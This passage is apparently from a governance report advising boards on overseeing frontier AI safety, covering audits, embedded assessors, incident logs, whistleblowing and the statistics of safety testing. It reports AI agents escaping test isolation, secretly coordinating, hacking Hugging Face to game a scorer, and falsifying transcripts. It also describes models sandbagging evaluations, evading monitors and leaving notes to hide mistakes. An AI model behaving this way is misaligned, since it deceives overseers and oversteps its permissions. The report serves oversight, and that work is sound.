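Committees can meet without executives in the room to hear from the safety lead, the head of audit and the people who ran the tests. Directors can then ask questions whose answers rarely appear in a report, such as which result the testers trust least, what they would have done with another month and whether anyone asked them to soften a sentence.

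An executive who chooses the guests for a committee's private sessions can still control what directors hear. The safety lead may also hold back, since the chief executive would easily guess who had complained. Committees can reduce both problems by holding a private session at every meeting and choosing some of the guests themselves. If they hold sessions only when they are worried, each one will reveal their concern to staff. When the safety lead's private answers match management's slides meeting after meeting, the sessions have probably stopped working.

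Directors also need someone to tell them whether an answer is any good. US law requires a listed company to pay for whatever advisers its audit committee considers necessary. A safety committee has no right to paid advisers unless the company grants that right, so its charter should include an advisory budget that management can't refuse.

Finding an adviser may be harder than paying for one. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Many people who understand frontier models work for a developer, have worked for one or would like to. A committee could also hire someone from drug trials or nuclear regulation, who can recognise a badly designed experiment without having trained a model.

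A common objection is that a committee with its own experts and budget will start managing the company. This is partly right, because directors who choose the tests and rewrite the safeguards can no longer judge that work independently, and executives can answer later criticism by saying that the board designed it. A committee can avoid most of this by letting its advisers examine anything but not give orders. If the advisers find a weak test, the committee tells management that the evidence is inadequate and leaves management to fix it.

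### Pulling the test records

A single percentage in a model report may summarise thousands of transcripts, which record what the tester asked, what the model replied and which commands it ran. A director can have an adviser compare the summary with 30 transcripts, which the adviser, rather than management, should pick at random.

A small random sample of transcripts is good for finding common faults. If 7 percent of the transcripts are faulty, a sample of 30 has about an 89 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one in a thousand is faulty, the chance falls to 3 percent. Even 300 clean transcripts would justify only about 95 percent confidence that the fault rate is below 1 percent. Sampling can therefore reveal that testers scored answers wrongly or that a broken tool made the model look harmless, but it is a poor way to look for rare, dangerous behaviour.

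The sample also has to come from a complete list. The deception at Hamaoka was that staff left out simulations, so an adviser should also ask for the abandoned and repeated runs. A sample from Anthropic's filter logs would have looked normal because it would have contained nothing from the contractor platforms, where logging was also off.

Management may object that the records are too sensitive. That can be a good reason not to publish them, but Delaware law lets a director inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. The company can address a real security concern by providing the records in a locked reading room or through an adviser qualified to handle details about weapons.

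There is a newer problem, which is that an AI agent may have tampered with the transcript.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and two reports on the attack came out on 26 August. OpenAI wrote the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and asked the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which explains how the agents came to attack another company.

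OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, some of which had mistakenly been made impossible to solve. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they noticed each other through a shared store of software and set up a message board. Within hours they could generate the secret code, or "flag", that proved an agent had solved its exercise. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

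| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's joint report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | About two months | Mainly 7 to 13 July |
| Investigators | OpenAI, with outside advisers | Three researchers, on site for six days in total |
| Main findings | OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping test environments; the agents also got into other outside systems | About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files; about 700 joined the attack; some falsified parts of their transcripts |
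| Outside its scope or thinly covered | Little on OpenAI's decisions and safety culture | Earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes |

A board with only OpenAI's report would have known that the agents acted as a group and that the company had missed warnings, which Axios reported under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It would have learned much less about what the agents were trying to do. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the joint report revealed how the agents coordinated their plans and tried to keep them secret.

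For a director, the most important of these details concern the transcripts. At least 20 percent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained successful falsifications. An agent could make it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the falsifications the researchers saw were small and meant to trick the scorer, not people. But developers use transcripts as evidence in many of their safety statements. A director who knows only that the agents escaped through a weak barrier will ask for a stronger one, but may not ask how the company can tell that its other test records are genuine.

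OpenAI had limited the investigation to roughly the week of the attack, so directors who had only the joint report would not have learned about the warnings missed in earlier weeks.

Neither document does much to explain management's choices. thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's account contains little reflection on its decisions or safety culture. METR and Redwood had no mandate to examine the company's response. Only the board was well placed to have someone other than management find out why staff who noticed early warning signs had not stopped the test. The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2026) said was overseeing the review, could have pressed for a wider investigation.

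The joint report's authors state most of its other limits. They had far too much material to read by hand in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they didn't notice the model lying but weren't confident they would have caught it. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' explanations. OpenAI has also found that the same model, during its training, left instructions for later versions to hide mistakes from users, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. The joint report may still be right, but a board relying on such work should ask how many of the model's conclusions a person checked.

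OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The researchers wrote that they had noted every redaction important to their conclusions. They changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented on a draft. Most of those edits were probably harmless, but a director could check in an afternoon by asking for the earlier draft.

### External auditors and four levels of assurance

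An external auditor checks a company's claims or controls against stated criteria, a broader and more regular task than investigating one attack. Because an "audit" can involve very different amounts of work, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence each audit deserves.

At level 1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. The audit can support conclusions about that system's properties but not about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the industry's current best practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.

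At Level 2, the auditor gets more non-public information, so its conclusions depend less on the company's word. The auditor also looks at risks across the organisation, including how the company makes safety decisions and uses models internally. Under the proposal, Level 2 is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Auditors at level 3 would assume even less and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At level 4, they would monitor the company continuously and could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is possible yet, and the proposal calls for research and pilots to change that. Auditors need deeper access at higher levels, including to the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance documents and staff.

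Suppose a developer tells a regulator that a model can't help anyone design a new biological weapon and that filters protect all its platforms. A level 1 auditor could repeat the tests on the model. Checking the claim about the filters would probably take a level 2 audit, because the auditor would have to look for platforms the developer had forgotten to mention. Neither audit could rule out that the developer was deliberately hiding something. A director who sees the words "independently audited" should therefore ask which level of audit it was.

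The proposal's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies. They know this work well and also stand to benefit from more of it.

The company being audited usually pays the auditor, which gives an auditor who wants another contract a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise their terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and make people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want other ways of paying for audits. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. That removes the most obvious pressure, but METR still needs companies to give it access for future investigations.

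Boards can make AI auditors less dependent on management without waiting for a new payment system. At a listed American company, the audit committee hires, pays and oversees the financial auditor, and a safety committee could do the same with an AI auditor. The auditor could then report findings that the head of research dislikes without fear of losing the job.

The committee should also read evaluators' full reports, not just the public summaries. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the weaknesses in its monitoring system, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and not to disclose the redacted material independently. Those terms gave OpenAI no reason to withhold the full report from its own directors.

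### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer, with access to its staff, systems or unreleased models. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised such assessors "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms of those agreements at length.

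| Assessor | What it will examine | Access and time | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and flagged behaviour; six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models while they train | Researchers working at OpenAI | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
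| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success | Versions of the model saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI promises public reporting in general |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training | Selected models, tests, results and safety cases; six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Nothing publicly about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

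These are useful questions. Apollo's is close to the one raised by the falsified transcripts, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. But these groups have much less access than an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that none of them gets access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

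Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees matter because they "help you find your blind spots". Limiting the board to employees on a management-approved list makes that less likely, since management may not have thought to include the person who knows about a blind spot.

Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless it confirms the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo disagrees with a redaction or OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers how that limits its conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to act reasonably, because public complaints from an assessor are embarrassing, but readers still don't learn what the evidence was. Directors could settle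 many of these disputes by reading the disputed passage.

OpenAI says no standards exist yet for embedded assessments. It says it developed its procedures with the assessors to balance access against security, confidentiality and independence, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed think the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week, even though Altman had already made his promise. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support much of what they say about access.

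The choice of Goodfire also raises a possible conflict of interest. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. thezvi thinks its work for OpenAI looks like ordinary contracting. The work may be excellent, but a committee should be wary of treating a possible takeover target as an independent check on the buyer.

None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi notes. For a board, this is the largest gap in what they will study. The state laws penalise a developer for misleading statements on that subject. OpenAI's directors will need internal audit or another outside auditor to check the company's compliance with its practices and commitments, however good the four reports are.

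### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced its own programme on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, which is much more open than Apollo's approved list.

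The company can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

Anthropic's conflict rules for evaluators are fairly strict. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they may not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. Other METR researchers also can't see the METR team's material, even if they work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents colleagues who might recognise a problem from helping.

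Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators have narrow assignments and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report. Anthropic has had to correct its rating for those weapons once, so directors have good reason to see SecureBio's full findings even if the company doesn't approve their publication. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

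Anthropic compares embedded assessors with the examiners whom governments station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security executive Jacob Krell says that large banks have teams of examiners and decades of established practice, whereas six people who read everything an employee can read will spend most of their time keeping up. Bank examiners also answer to a government, while Anthropic chose METR. Krell still thinks the arrangement is a real step forward. It seems closer to Brundage and colleagues' second level than the narrower work at OpenAI does.

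The METR team could be very useful to Anthropic's two-person safety committee because it is already on site and has time to read what part-time directors can't. The committee could ask to meet the team alone every quarter and make sure nothing in the contract stops an assessor from calling a director. It should also ask which areas METR didn't have time to examine. METR has said its report will describe the limits of its work, but a board may need that list sooner.

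### The planned standards authority

If each developer chooses its own assessors and writes their terms, the results are hard to compare. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that by early 2027 the three companies hope to launch a body that could help, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Drawing on later reports, Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

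Certification of AI safety auditors would help a safety committee choose one, much as accountancy qualifications help an audit committee. A shared definition of an incident would also let directors ask why, for example, their company logs half as many incidents as a competitor.

The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA. The AI companies at first wanted federal oversight as well, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. The new body would therefore belong to the companies whose auditors it certifies, and nobody has announced how it would enforce its standards. Reactor operators own INPO in the same way, but AI developers lack the shared accident costs that give reactor operators a reason to want strict inspections.

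### Incident logs

An incident log should record every time a control failed or a model went beyond what it was allowed to do, even if nobody was hurt. Directors need to see the individual entries as well as the total. Someone can keep an event off the log by deciding it isn't an incident, or keep it from reaching the board by giving it a low severity rating.

Boards can use incident lists compiled by outsiders to test whether a company's own log is complete. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some, agents escaped test environments, made up results or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had taken part in the exercise, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)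 explains that each participant received a private report before METR published its general one. Participants also approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. A director at any of these companies can therefore ask for the private report and check that every incident in it is also in the company's log.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and the figure can't be compared directly with METR's, which covers four companies and an earlier period. But OpenAI's directors now have another list to compare with their own log. If incidents are missing from the log, someone should find out whether staff never noticed them or noticed and decided they didn't count.

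METR wants developers to log such events systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived people. They would then try to trace the behaviour to the models' training. A board could adopt most of this by resolution. It could also require management to tell the committee chair within a day whenever an agent escapes a test environment, because a quarterly log would have reached OpenAI's directors long after the attack.

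A log without any near misses suggests that people aren't looking or aren't writing things down.

### What staff tell the board

Staff can tell directors about a problem that no auditor was looking for. SB 53 requires large developers to give employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report problems inside the company. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation.

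The quarterly reports to directors also go to officers and must include the company's responses, but the company doesn't have to send them to an officer or director whom an employee has accused of wrongdoing. The law doesn't specify who runs the channel, so the company could choose a lawyer who reports to management. That lawyer could reduce a three-page letter to one line in a table. The committee should ask for the original wording, with names removed where necessary, although this may not hide the writer's identity on a team of five.

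A quarter with no reports may mean that nothing was wrong or that nobody trusted the channel. The law also doesn't cover everyone who might notice a danger. A salesperson or an outside contractor, for example, may have no right to use the channel unless the company opens it to them.

SB 53 also forbids retaliation against covered employees who report these dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR. That omission became important in October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal identified them as the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

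Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It gave no details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

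The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In an open letter, the researchers wrote that they had acted within the norms of the time and that they worried former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

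Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled. Its directors are better placed to judge. The researchers addressed their letter to the board and the Safety and Security Committee, among others. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* also quotes their claim that they communicated with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". Any directors involved would remember those conversations. The committee could also have a lawyer who doesn't work for management read the investigation file and report on whether the company applied its rules as it had in earlier cases.

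Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, the board has a problem, because employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an outside evaluator may avoid METR's and Apollo's assessors. The approved list won't reassure them. The committee could reduce the damage by telling staff in writing what they may share with an assessor and promising that nobody will be punished for a good-faith mistake. OpenAI says it will continue to be extremely forgiving of such mistakes, so it should be able to agree to that promise.

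David Robinson left OpenAI after the dismissals. In three and a half years there, he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He then wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's culture was broken and that the company was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He wants AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and better science before anyone builds much more capable systems.

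OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* says the company also pointed to its work with outside evaluators and to better monitoring during training. The passages that Mint quotes criticise the company's pace and excessive optimism, not the accuracy of the reports Robinson oversaw. His criticism is partly a matter of judgement, and another experienced person might think the company careful enough. But a director about to approve a safety report would want to know that the person in charge of writing it had such doubts. A committee could have asked him about them by meeting him privately before each of those 12 launches.

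## What a board can credibly attest to

After hearing from auditors, advisers and staff, a board still has to decide which claims to attest to. A regulator can rely on an attestation only if the people who sign it have evidence for the claim. Safety documents make this difficult because they often mix claims that a non-specialist could check quickly with claims that even leading specialists couldn't settle.

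### Five kinds of claim

The truth of "We ran the test in August" depends only on what happened that month, while the truth of "The risk is low" depends on things that haven't happened and may never happen.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence a board can hold | What the board can sign | What to leave to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past fact | "We tested this version for help with biological weapons" | Dated test records that an internal auditor has checked | That the test took place, and how many times | The results, to the head of testing |
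| Process | "We followed our safety framework" | Proof for each step the framework requires, and a list of disputed readings | That the company took the listed steps, with exceptions named | The legal reading, to the general counsel |
| Control effectiveness | "Our filters block requests for weapons" | The test design, the results and a complete list of platforms | That it received these results and knows of no unreported failure | The estimated failure rate, to the executive who runs the filters and an outside statistician |
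| Judgement | "The risk of catastrophe is low" | The argument, the dissents and any outside reviews | That it questioned the people responsible and considered the dissents | The judgement itself, to the expert or executive who made it |
| Promise | "We will stop training if the model escapes" | A budget, a stopping rule and a person with authority to apply it | The promise | Carrying it out, to the chief executive |

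Claims about past facts are the safest for directors to sign, but they can mislead if they are incomplete, as the Hamaoka filing was. If the company ran the August test six times, directors should sign only a statement that accounts for all six runs.

Claims about safeguards often go wrong over where the safeguard operates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the safeguards on the company's public products would have prevented July's attack on Hugging Face, based on tests it ran afterwards. That may well be right, but the agents that carried out the attack weren't running behind those safeguards.

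A board with no virologist can credibly attest to how experts reached a judgement about virology, including whether anyone qualified disagreed, but its signature adds nothing to the judgement itself.

Boards are well placed to sign promises, because they control the budget and can dismiss an executive who breaks one. They should be wary of deadlines the company can't predict. OpenAI missed such a deadline when Astra reached the Critical category for cyber risk before the company had updated its Preparedness Framework. A calendar date would have been easier to plan for and to check.

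### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose testers try 300 times to get past a developer's safeguards and obtain forbidden help, and they fail every time. Management wants to tell a regulator that "our safeguards prevent misuse".

If the safeguards let through 1 percent of such attempts, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. A higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 1 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of tests, which gives 3/300, or 1 percent.

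The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, and they rarely are. A tester who thinks of disguising a request as fiction will usually write several versions of it, and a filter that catches one will probably catch most of the others. Suppose the 300 attempts are really 30 ideas in ten versions each, and that results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always succeed or fail together. The *design effect* measures how much this overlap shrinks the sample:

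1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

Dividing 300 by 5.5 leaves about 55 effective tests. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/55, or about 5 percent, which is about five times the bound for 300 independent tests.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. Testers can't estimate it from a round in which nothing got through, so they have to use earlier rounds or make a cautious guess. At a correlation of 1, the company has only 30 effective tests and the bound rises to about 10 percent. Directors will learn more by asking how many different ideas the testers tried than how many tests they ran.

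Even a 1 percent failure rate may be high for a safeguard. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. At a 5 percent failure rate, success is almost certain. The safeguards may still stop the attacker if the company notices the attempts and closes the account, but its ability to do so needs a separate test.

Neither bound covers attacks unlike those the testers sampled. Repeating the sampled attacks thousands of times won't reveal whether a new one invented next month will work.

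A statement that the evidence supports would be longer:

> In November we tried 30 kinds of attack, in ten versions each, on the released model through its public interface. None got the model to give the forbidden help. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same attack, we have 95 percent confidence that attacks of these kinds succeed less than about 5 percent of the time. We have no estimate for other kinds of attack.

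The head of safeguards and a statistician should sign the estimate. The board can attest that it received these results, that internal audit found no missing runs, and that it knows of no platform where the safeguards are off.

OpenAI has published comparable figures for Astra. On a set of attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, "prevents misuse" would be a poor description of the model's own refusals. OpenAI also relies on separate filters and account monitoring.

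Another test tempted the models to attack the security systems around a difficult exercise instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI rightly warned that these figures describe test conditions, not normal use. However, its announcement doesn't give the number of runs, which is needed to interpret Astra's zero. If there were 30 independent runs, Astra's true rate could be nearly 10 percent, whereas 3,000 would lower the upper bound to 0.1 percent.

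### What the tests can miss

Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to use the ability once, but proving that it lacks one is much harder because they may not have found the right way to draw it out. OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a model may refuse to do something it can do (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). Irregular, an outside security lab, gave GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 turns per hacking challenge and made it continue when it gave up early.

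Careful testers can still get very different results from the same model. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network attacks, where one success in 16 tries counted as a pass. It solved none of the challenges in Irregular's separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios. A company that had run only Irregular's scenarios might have reported that the model couldn't carry out such attacks. Directors can attest to which tests the company ran and how hard the testers tried, but they should leave any claim that the model cannot do something to an expert who will defend it.

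A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that this may be more common than it believes. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model's written reasoning was about avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

Developers read that reasoning partly to catch such behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra could underperform in tests without being caught when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI notes that its evidence comes largely from such artificial tests, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But the calculation for the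 300 tests assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as outside one, and if it doesn't, running more tests won't correct the estimate.

Finally, the product changes after external testing ends. Irregular and Apollo both examined a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex, so someone had to judge that the released version was similar enough for the test results to apply. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. A board's attestation could likewise name the model version and safeguards it covers, and state that it expires when either changes materially.

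### "Cannot rule out", "meets" and "low"

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber risk, the category below Critical. The company had no definitive evidence that the model belonged there but could not rule it out. In August it said much the same about Astra and the Critical category, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

"Cannot rule out" is a claim about the limits of the company's knowledge. A board can sign such a statement if it has seen which questions the tests left open. The phrase was useful in February because it brought stronger safeguards into force before the evidence was complete. But it doesn't indicate how likely the danger is, and it would soon become uninformative if a company used it for every model.

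The Critical classification is a stronger claim, but OpenAI could support it with examples. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, so the company had some room to argue that Astra fell short, but it chose the more cautious classification.

OpenAI also wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is the judgement that permits a release under its framework, and it is far harder to support with examples. Two days later, the OpenAI overview disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. The two statements are compatible because OpenAI treats monitoring as a second layer behind the model's own training. Still, any director asked to endorse the statement about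 safeguards should have seen the monitoring results.

The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 contains several kinds of claim. Anthropic states that it has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a way round the safeguards that could do the worst kind of damage. The value of that statement depends on how thoroughly the company searched. Anthropic also judges that the model hasn't crossed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, partly because the model is similar to Claude Mythos 5.1, which had several of the same disqualifying weaknesses. The reasoning is sensible, but a mistake about the older model would carry over to the new one.

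Anthropic also claims that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work, and adds that external testing was "consistent with this determination". METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over ten business days, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the text. METR said that it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and had not assessed the model's alignment. A director can therefore accurately say that the testing was "consistent with" Anthropic's determination, but not that METR confirmed it.

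Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers readers to its August report. Earlier in the year it had called the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" and Opus 5's alignment risk "very low". Anthropic said it later moved to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The rating combines how likely a catastrophe is with how sure the company is of its estimate. A board should ask for the two separately, and for a numerical range if the experts are willing to give one.

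Claims can also become stronger between the system card and the public announcement. According to the system card, Opus 5.5 performs "similarly or better" than Opus 5 on every reported test of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model "more resistant" without mentioning the similar results. The difference is small, but the state laws apply to announcements as well as filings, so whoever signs the system card should read the announcement too.

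### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

A developer's claim to have followed its safety framework can be hard to audit because people may disagree about what the framework requires. The release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to such a dispute over OpenAI's framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke OpenAI's framework and therefore California's SB 53. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

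OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this. The company conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

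Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model was autonomous enough. The company admitted that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The system card describes the model's performance in simulated network attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". That improvement doesn't prove the model was autonomous enough, but OpenAI seems to have applied a different standard of proof to autonomy than to cyber risk. It treated the model as High in cyber risk because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because the model hadn't demonstrated it.

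Nolan reports that the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53's good-faith exception might protect a reasonable statement about compliance, but it doesn't clearly excuse a failure to follow the framework.

A board in OpenAI's position could have signed a statement like this: "We read the framework as requiring these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy. Based on indirect tests, our Safety Advisory Group found that this model does not have it. We did not apply the safeguards." If the facts were right, a regulator could disagree with this statement but could hardly call it misleading. The general counsel should sign this interpretation of the framework before anyone knows which models it will exempt from the safeguards.

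In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, Zvi complains that Anthropic described its new threshold for novel weapons in the card as a clarification, although its own policy called the change a revision. Whatever a developer calls such a change, directors should ask whether the new wording would have changed the answer for any past model.

OpenAI faced another question of interpretation in July. After the Hugging Face attack, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model responsible appeared to have met the Critical definition while OpenAI was using it internally, and the founder of the Midas Project agreed. OpenAI evidently decided otherwise, since it later called Astra the first model it had classified as Critical.

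Directors should also check which framework a compliance claim refers to. The document OpenAI wrote for California and the EU covers the models the company releases, but internal use only "in some cases". OpenAI could truthfully say "We followed our framework" about that document without showing whether it followed its Preparedness Framework.

### Safety cases

When management's conclusion is a judgement, a safety case lets directors see how the parts of the argument fit together. The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Other dangerous industries already use safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about them in frontier AI "nascent".

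Anthropic organises the misalignment chapter of its August report in much this way, under eight numbered claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, general misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, its knowledge of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. According to the headings, two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two "somewhat unlikely".

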